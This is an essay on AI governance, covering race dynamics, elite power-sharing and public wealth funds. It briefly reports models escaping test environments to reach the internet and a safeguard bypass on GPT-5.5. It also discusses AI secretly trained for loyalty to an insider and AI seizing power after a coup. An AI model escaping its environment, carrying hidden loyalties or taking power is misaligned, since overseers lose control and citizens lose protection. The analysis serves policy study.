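Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) stressed that governments developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies and commercial uses drive AI research. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of these companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Each company head can decide to release a model that may harm millions of people, although the harm would come later and through people who misuse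 the model. Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch.

Outside checks on these decisions are weak. In April 2026, Transformer reported, Britain's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it released the model, but the institute could not confirm that the final version was secure. Private control tends to concentrate power within a country, though customers get much of the economic benefit as long as several companies compete.

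Ease of copying has the opposite effect. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian account of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, notes that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, whereas inspectors can track the materials for a bomb. Justin Sherman's *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (2026) adds that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. Copying spreads the benefits of AI but also gives dangerous capabilities to more people, though both effects are limited because running a copied model on a large scale still takes many chips. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed a treaty that would use this limit by allowing powerful chips only in countries with adequate domestic rules.

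Unlike a bomb, an AI system can form plans of its own, and AI systems already sometimes do things their developers have forbidden. The *Foreign Affairs* essay cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These incidents did no large-scale damage, so people disagree about what they show about stronger systems. The danger makes a race less stable, since a developer may lose control of its system while trying to stay ahead. It also gives rivals a shared interest in caution, because one country's uncontrolled system could harm them all.

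Large profits make restraint much more expensive for AI than for nuclear weapons. The nuclear arsenal cost the United States an average of about $100 billion a year from 1940 to 1996, so building fewer bombs would have saved money. If AI added 1% to a $30 trillion economy, a one-year delay would cost $300 billion. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, consider the analogy flawed mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology that nearly every industry can use. *The AI Trilemma*, an interview with Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a related problem for American policymakers, who want growth and a lead over China, protection from catastrophe, and the support of an anxious public.

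These profits favour sharing, because companies earn them by selling AI widely. But they also make any joint limit unstable, because every participant can gain by breaking it. Nuclear diplomats had an easier bargain to offer. Under the "Atoms for Peace" plan that President Eisenhower announced in 1953, countries could receive civilian nuclear technology if they gave up using it for weapons. The same offer is hard to make for AI because a single model can both write business software and help plan a cyberattack.

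Even the nuclear system was less successful than people who want to copy it often assume. The *Foreign Affairs* essay credits much of its success to pressure, cost and luck. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland found theirs too expensive. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them today. The system may have helped keep that number down, but it could not stop states that were determined to build the bomb, as India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea did.

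### The race as a game

Whether rivals can agree to slow down depends partly on how each ranks four outcomes: racing alone, both holding back, both racing, and holding back alone. The table shows these rankings in three standard games, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 4 |
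| Both race | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

Chicken differs only in that both states racing is the worst outcome. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A state should race if it expects its rival to hold back, and hold back if it expects its rival to race. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will race regardless. If the numbers in the table measure real benefits and the two states choose independently, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy has each racing half the time, so both race a quarter of the time.

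A government's view of AI determines which game it thinks it is playing. If it fears losing the race more than an accident or a war, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it considers a reckless race worse than defeat, the game is chicken. If it would rather hold back with its rival than win alone, the game is a trust dilemma, and the government races only out of fear that its rival will. The trust dilemma is also called the stag hunt, which is the game Kluth proposed.

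Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman study how racing affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of care *s* between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* equals 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

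Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the follower must lower its own care to just below *s* − *d* to win. This is worthwhile if *s* − *d* exceeds (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore take no more care than *d* ÷ *e* without being overtaken, and the risk of disaster is 1 − *d* ÷ *e*, or zero if *d* is larger than *e*.

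| Leader's advantage | Risk if enmity is 1 | Risk if enmity is 0.5 | Risk if enmity is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages come from the model and do not estimate real risks, but they show why a close race can be more dangerous than a one-sided one. A large lead reduces the risk but makes a single winner more likely, whereas lower enmity reduces the risk even when the teams stay close. A rival has less to lose from defeat if it can count on a good share of the winner's gains, so a believable promise to share would make the race safer as well as fairer.

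More competitors make disaster more likely. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and all capabilities lie between 0 and 1, two complete enemies face a 50% risk of disaster and five face 80%. In the market for AI, by contrast, more suppliers lower prices and help users. A policy that brings in more competitors may therefore share the gains more widely while increasing the danger.

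Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can increase the risk. When two complete enemies learn both teams' capabilities, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that find they are close in capability cut their safety work sharply. This seems to count against MAIM's call for transparency, but the teams in the model can't make agreements or punish a reckless rival. The model therefore leaves out how inspections could help states enforce a joint limit.

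### Why the case for racing may undermine itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

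A rival that understood the stakes might go to war to stop a US project to build superintelligence. If the rival could steal the results, it might stay close enough not to need a war, but then the United States would not gain its advantage. Good security would protect the US lead but make an attack more likely. The United States could avoid this dilemma if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, but then they would not be racing either. It might keep the project secret, but that would be very hard on such a scale. Or the rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

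The second danger is loss of control, which would be worst with a system able to defeat every army. Such a system would need to improve very quickly to gain that advantage before rivals could respond, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government as well as foreign ones. They might then end democracy at home, even if their country had joined the race to defend it.

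Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it alone races, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because racing alone is assumed to be worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

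Their argument is therefore persuasive to a leader who accepts that winning would probably end in war, loss of control or a coup. A leader who thinks the risks are small will still want to race. Katzke and Futerman describe such a case themselves. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. By the same reasoning, an agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10% would make holding back the better choice.

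Much then depends on whether states could verify such an agreement. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is one of the weaker parts of their case, because the companies that say they aim to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public and use many of the same chips and staff for both.

### Steps towards restraint in 2026

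When Dario Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down in September 2026, he proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but it would fall much further behind if it slowed down and its rivals didn't. Neither promise included a joint limit on speed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported that month.

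On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several technology companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised strong internal controls, independent external audits, board supervision, and attention to cyber and biological risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dan Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it is voluntary and lacks effective enforcement. Audits could better inform the public and rival companies if the auditors published their findings. But a company that broke its promise would risk only its reputation, which is a weak deterrent when the prize is very large.

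The United States and China took a smaller step after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned the next exchange for no later than November. Like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, the channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not restrict what either side may build.

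Some American analysts do not want the talks to go further. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China invest so heavily in it. Katzke and Futerman start from a similar belief but reach the opposite conclusion. The two pairs disagree mainly about whether a state could trust its rival to keep an agreement and whether, without one, it could control the AI it built.

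LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that, as with nuclear weapons, governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Domestic rules would also make a treaty easier to verify, because a government that does not know what its own companies are training can't assure another government that they are staying within a limit.

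## Under what political conditions do those in power share?

Deterrence and treaties may keep one state from dominating another, but they don't require any government to treat its own people well. Many governments do, and one explanation is that rulers share when they depend on large numbers of people for work, taxes, soldiers and consent. If machines one day supply the work, tax revenue and soldiers, rulers might find that they can do without consent too.

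### Why rulers need the people they rule

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of online essays, gives two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. People bring in money as taxpayers or employees, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling.

Suppose a year of school costs the government $10,000 and raises a pupil's later earnings by $2,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government eventually gets back $24,000, so even a ruler who cares nothing for children has a reason to build schools. If machines did all the work and schooling no longer raised anyone's earnings, the government would get nothing back. It might still pay for schools, but only because parents could vote it out or cause trouble.

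Rulers have also needed people to fight. *The Intelligence Curse* takes an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze made good weapons but was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors dominated the battlefield. Once smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Armies of autonomous drones could have the opposite effect by letting a few people win battles without many soldiers.

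### Why elites extended the vote

The rich men who controlled Britain's Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although they could expect poorer voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that they did so to prevent a revolution.

An example based on their model shows why the elite could not simply pay people to stay calm. Suppose 80% of the population are poor and earn 50 each, while the rest earn 300 each. The government can tax everyone at up to 40% and divide the money equally. At higher rates, people would switch to work it can't tax. A revolution always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it destroys half of all output.

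| | Yearly income of a poor person | Yearly income of a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| The elite rules and pays nothing | 50 | 300 |
| Revolution | 62.5 | 0 |
| Democracy with the highest tax | 70 | 220 |

The elite would rather pay the tax than lose everything. But the poor can organise a revolt only in some years, and an elite that pays in those years will stop once the threat has passed. Suppose the poor can revolt in one year out of ten, and people value each year at 90% of the one before. To a poor person, the most generous temporary payments are then worth about as much as a steady income of 54, while a revolution is worth as much as a steady 62.5. The poor will therefore revolt unless they get the vote, which lets them set the tax in every later year. The vote solves a commitment problem within a country, similar to the one Fearon described between states.

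A more frequent threat of revolt can make democracy less likely. If the poor could revolt in four years out of five, temporary payments would be worth about 66, and the elite could keep the peace without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party, introduced a welfare state long before it became a parliamentary democracy. The result is less clear between these two extremes. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their original proposition.

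British data fit the account fairly well. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War must have caused some of that increase. A growing number of skilled workers also contributed to the fall in inequality.

Revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But Democratic Audit points out that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. Elites may also have extended the vote because they came to believe in wider voting rights, because rival factions wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for change. Acemoglu and Robinson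 accept that all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but consider fear of revolution the main reason poorer men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

Automation could remove that fear if owners could disable their automated factories, or if police robots could put down any uprising. In the example, a revolution that destroyed more than 60% of output would leave the poor with less than they had before, so they would not revolt and the elite would pay nothing.

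People who already have the vote are in a stronger position in the model, which assumes that nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that people are hard to exclude from politics once they have voting rights and parties. Much of that difficulty comes from people's ability to strike, protest or refuse orders, so excluding them could become easier as machines took over their work.

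### Governments that live on oil

Oil gives a government money that doesn't depend on how productive its citizens are. Political scientists call a state funded mainly by such income a rentier state. The "resource curse" is the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse government and poorer people than their wealth would suggest.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats spend on welfare when they fear losing power. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes their comparison of two oil-rich countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, where the sultan had faced a long rebellion in the province of Dhofar, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small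 circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Norway shows that an oil state can share for reasons other than fear of revolt. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, and Drago and Laine put the country's oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But when Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry, therefore finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

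Researchers disagree about whether oil itself causes autocracy. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte found that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources, according to NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010). If war or corruption ruins other industries, oil makes up most of what remains, even if the country has little of it.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) compared each country with its own past and found no sign that dependence on oil and minerals undermined democracy. The 2011 published version argues that earlier studies mistook lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, would probably have different governments even if neither had any oil.

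Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, which begin in 1800, and found that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then took over the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

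From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the difference was fivefold. Most resource-rich countries eventually became more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had noted, but Andersen and Ross showed that other countries had moved much further towards democracy.

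The timing supports the idea that oil affects politics when the money reaches the ruler, but it is not conclusive, because the collapse of communism around 1990 brought democracy to many European countries that had little oil. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, but Norway is evidence that oil need not destroy an established democracy.

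Private companies now receive most of the income from AI, as Western firms once did from oil. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political danger may grow when governments begin to rely on that income. Taxing AI would give a government more to share with its citizens, but would also make it less dependent on their taxes.

### When people stop being a good investment

Drago and Laine expect automation to do more than oil has to weaken the reasons to share. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, offices and army, and has to prepare for the oil to run out. A government with AI and robots that could do all of this work would have neither concern. Companies would have no reason to pay workers, and as labour's share of income fell, the government would collect its revenue mainly from AI companies.

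People might still prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that parents without an income couldn't pay them and that the government would gain nothing financially from paying them. Competition between states would also discourage sharing, because a country that paid all its citizens an income might fall behind one that spent the money on computing power.

The main objection is that institutions often outlast the conditions that produced them. Retired people do little paid work, yet in most democracies they receive a large share of public spending, because they vote and have legal rights to their pensions. Courts also protect the savings of people who produce nothing. The landowners who dominated Britain's House of Lords could block legislation until 1911, decades after falling grain prices began to reduce the value of their estates.

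Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly, but expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, and that industrial societies later became freer because they needed educated workers and prosperous consumers. No democracy has yet supported a majority that nobody needs as workers or soldiers. Pensioners are a limited precedent because they are a minority, most voters have older relatives, and nearly everyone expects to retire.

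Great wealth would make generosity cheaper, and Drago and Laine agree that abundance could keep people comfortable even if they lost their power. But they see no natural limit to greed or to competition between states, and they would not trust any arrangement that leaves ordinary people without power. Property rights, laws and elections offer more protection in the first decades of automation than later, when those in power could ignore them with little consequence.

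### When institutions drift away from human interests

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that companies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people for work, decisions, art and even companionship, people gradually lose influence over these systems. This process does not require a selfish elite or an AI that wants power.

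Suppose one company's directors read every proposal its AI makes, while a competitor's directors approve proposals automatically. If the AI is usually right, the competitor moves faster and takes the first company's customers. Each decision to delegate is sensible, but eventually nobody understands the business well enough to change its direction. A government might delegate its officials' decisions in the same way and end up with an efficient administration that citizens can't influence. Losses of control in one area make losses in others worse, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In Drago and Laine's account, the owners of AI win at everyone else's expense, but in this scenario even the owners may lose control.

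Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out resistance. He accepts that social systems affect one another but notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider only effects that make the problem worse. People also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise lead to protests, new parties and bans long before people had lost it. Jedlička expects such reactions to change the course of events and warns that they could themselves cause serious conflict.

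Other critics doubt that AI-run companies would stop serving their shareholders. Most shareholders know very little about what their companies do, yet the companies still pay them. If AI systems followed instructions reasonably well, the more likely result would be rich owners and powerless workers.

These objections make a complete loss of human control seem less likely, but they do not show that resistance would succeed or that the owners would share. People can organise resistance more easily against something they can see. A new data centre can provoke local opposition, while many small decisions to accept an AI's advice may not.

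### When a coup needs few helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a faster route, in which a few people use AI to seize a country. Davidson also wrote the essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

People who want to seize power have always needed others to obey them. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to take control of the country, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If a plan needs ten commanders and each has an 80% chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all ten obey is 11%. Replacing the commanders with machines that always obey would remove the risk of refusal.

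Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to that person, and the armed forces might then adopt those systems. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents and develop new weapons.

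In his interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson points out that officials can also resist a doubtful order by delaying it or questioning whether it is legal. He fears that a few hundred or a few thousand people might control the most powerful systems if companies used them mainly to develop even better AI.

One reply is that the plotters would be taking an enormous risk, because their AI might keep power for itself after the coup. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* noted that the plotters would have to trust the AI, because they couldn't easily use people to control it while it took over the country. This risk should discourage careful plotters, but it would not protect the country from reckless ones.

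A better protection is for developers to train AI systems to reject unlawful orders, and for outside auditors to test them for hidden loyalties. Several companies or branches of government could also have access to equally capable AI, so that no group could overpower the rest. Davidson himself thinks AI could strengthen democracy by helping slow-moving institutions respond faster. These safeguards work only if people adopt them before someone has enough power to prevent it.

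### Bargaining power and the choice of technology

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not benefit workers automatically. Workers gain when it creates useful new jobs for them and when they have enough bargaining power to claim part of the profits. Both depend on choices, such as whether inventors and employers try to make workers more productive or to replace them.

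Acemoglu and Johnson use the Industrial Revolution as one of their main examples. Early textile machinery let employers replace skilled craftsmen, often with poorly paid women and children, while Parliament banned trade unions. Later the railways created many kinds of work, from engineering to running stations, and increased demand for coal and iron. Workers also organised, won legal recognition for their unions in 1871 and gained the vote in stages. Real wages rose after the long lag that Allen described.

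The part of this argument about bargaining power fits the timing poorly. Wages began to rise around 1840, about three decades before unions had secure legal protection or many urban workers could vote. Railways spread at about the right time, so the example better supports the claim about technology. Allen's explanation rests on investment and does not require a change in who held power. Unions and voting rights probably mattered more for working hours, factory safety and the later growth of public spending.

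Choosing technologies that help workers is also difficult, because their effects are hard to predict. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's job, but they made branches cheaper to run. American banks opened more branches and for many years employed more tellers than before.

Still, industrial robots have had different effects in different countries, which suggests that the technology alone does not determine the result. In studies that Marciniak reviews, robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. In Germany they replaced factory jobs, but other work, mainly in services, prevented a comparable fall in total local employment. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment because firms expanded. Marciniak concludes that who benefits from higher productivity depends on competition, ownership, taxes, demand for labour and whether workers can influence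 how employers use the technology.

Full automation would remove the bargaining power workers get from being able to strike. Voting rights and ownership could still give people a claim on output, so workers have reason to secure both while employers still need their labor.

### What people can observe before full automation

These accounts imply several conditions under which those in power are likely to share. People can check some of them now, but they can't properly test a few until machines have replaced most workers and soldiers.

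| Condition | What people can observe now | What remains unknown until later |
|---|---|---|
| The government needs its citizens' taxes | How much revenue comes from wages and how much from AI companies | Whether it would fund schools and incomes that earn it nothing |
| Citizens can remove their rulers | Whether governments that lose elections leave office | Whether they would leave if they had an obedient automated army |
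| Force requires many people's cooperation | How many soldiers and officials machines have replaced, and whether AI refuses unlawful orders in tests | Whether it would refuse them in a real coup |
| Workers can influence technology | Union membership and legal rights to consultation | What could replace this influence once nobody needs workers |
| No small group controls the best AI | How capable the systems on sale are, and who may use them | What companies or governments have kept secret |

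The sources of government revenue are among the easiest signs to measure. Drago and Laine report that company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest watching whether rich countries' finances become more like those of oil states. This sign is useful but not sufficient, since Norway also gets a large part of its revenue from oil. Among countries with similar finances, those whose voters can still replace the government and whose courts can overrule it are in much less danger.

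Control over the best AI is much harder to observe. Davidson notes that outsiders can see a company building data centres, but it could improve its software very quickly without their knowing. Independent evaluators inside AI companies could reduce that uncertainty if they were free to report what they found.

Political effects may also appear late. Andersen and Ross found that oil income had a much larger effect on democracy when they measured it over three to seven years instead of one. If income from AI worked similarly, a country's elections and courts could look healthy for several years after its government stopped depending on its citizens.

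## What plans exist for sharing the gains, and can they be relied on?

If people lose their bargaining power once machines can replace them, they will need a claim on the gains that does not depend on their work. Proposals take four main forms. Governments can tax capital or profits and spend the money on their citizens. A public wealth fund can give citizens a lasting stake by holding assets and either spending the returns on their behalf or paying them out. Companies or their owners can give people shares directly. Or a company can sign a Windfall Clause, a contract that commits it in advance to hand over part of any extraordinarily large profits.

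| | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital or profits | Owners or companies | Whoever the government chooses | Wealth or profits in each tax year | The legislature |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that must hand over shares | Citizens | The fund's returns | The legislature |
| Direct gift of shares | The donor, or all the company's shareholders | People the donor chooses | The donor's decision | The donor until the transfer, then nobody |
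| Windfall Clause | The company that signs | Recipients under the contract, possibly worldwide | Profits above a set share of world output | The parties to the contract, or a state that won't enforce it |

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, but its size isn't guaranteed. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the dividend is part of the ordinary budget. The fund's capital was safer because the state constitution forbids spending it.

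### What a 5% stake would pay

A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion. Divided equally, that would be a one-time payment of $147 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $6 to each of the world's 8.2 billion people. If a fund kept the stake and earned 4% a year, it could pay each American about $6 a year, or each person in the world 24 cents.

| Stake | Total value | Per American, once | Per person worldwide, once |
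|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
| 50% of $1 trillion | $500 billion | $1,471 | $61 |
| 5% of $100 trillion | $5 trillion | $14,706 | $610 |
| 50% of $100 trillion | $50 trillion | $147,059 | $6,098 |

At the same 4% return, a fund would need $85 trillion to pay every American $10,000 a year. That is 1,700 times the value of the first stake in the table. A small stake in one company can therefore pay for research or help a particular group of workers, but it can't replace a nation's wages unless the company grows enormously.

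### Anthropic's fund and Musk's shares

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might donate to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It may not use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

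Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, reported that the company had not disclosed the baseline and would publish details of the fund's governance in the following months. The exact rule for the steps could make a large difference to the fund's share. If the company's value rose tenfold and each step required a value 50% higher than the previous step, the fund could receive up to 15% of the shares. If each step instead required an increase equal to half the original baseline, it could receive up to 41%.

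Other promises are larger than the fund. The founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic matches shares that employees pledge to donate. Together with the fund, these promises bring the total for public purposes to roughly 20% of the company, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) valued the company at $2.01 trillion at the start of trading, which would make 5% worth about $100 billion, or $296 per American. By the next day the price had fallen close to the $83 at which Anthropic (2026) had sold the shares, before closing at $88.91. For comparison, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* estimates that the company's 5,300 employees hold shares worth $232 billion, about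 $44 million each on average.

The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Moving shares into it does not yet give the public anything, because Anthropic still controls them. The public gains when the fund gives shares away or sells them and spends the money, which leaves the other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that the fund could switch between different kinds of giving. Using shares also lets the company give without spending cash, which it needs for about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

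The people who control Anthropic will therefore greatly influence what the fund does. Zinner explains that the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which lets them choose three of the seven directors. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four. The trustees appoint their own successors and get no share of the profits through the trust, so they should find it easier than ordinary directors to put the public first. But all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over safety. They could also do so in a dispute over money.

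Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, so a worker who hoped for help from the fund could not sue.

Musk responded to the announcement by saying that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and the next day he promised a share of SpaceX to "every kid in America" in 2027. SpaceX, the rocket company he runs, also develops AI. One share for each of about 73 million American children, at $147.96 a share, would be worth close to $11 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*. That is less than 1% of the company. Musk called the gift "the first of many" but didn't explain how it would work. He would bear the cost if he gave his own shares, but all SpaceX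 shareholders would bear it if the company issued new ones.

A direct gift has one advantage over a fund, because the donor can't take it back or change its purpose. In 2015, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised 99% of their Facebook shares to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company. They have since chosen to move its focus from education and social causes towards biomedical research, though that may be a good use of the money.

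The weakness of a direct gift is that people can sell it. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of owners ended up with much of Russian industry. Barring children from selling until they are adults would delay this problem but might not prevent it.

### Promises made before the profits exist

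"The Windfall Clause", a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, proposed that companies commit to sharing enormous profits while nobody knew which of them, if any, would make them. A promise costs a company little at that stage because the company will probably never have to pay, and it gains goodwill in return.

O'Keefe and his colleagues defined a windfall by a company's yearly profit as a share of world output. In their example, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, the calculation is as follows.

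| Yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10% |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | 34% |

The payments would be small in most futures but very large if the gains became as concentrated as some people fear. The recipients could live anywhere, which sets the clause apart from most taxes and public funds. The clause also does not discourage a company from earning an ordinary profit.

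But a company can become very powerful without reporting a profit. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading but was still losing money, so it would have owed nothing. A company that spent all its income on chips and research could avoid paying for years while it grew more powerful. A clause based partly on market value, as Anthropic's fund is, would be harder to avoid in this way.

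Enforcement is the more serious problem. A court can make an ordinary company keep a contract, but a company with profits equal to a tenth of world output might influence the government that runs the court. The clause is therefore less reliable for the largest windfalls than for moderately large ones, which a state could still collect. No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause.

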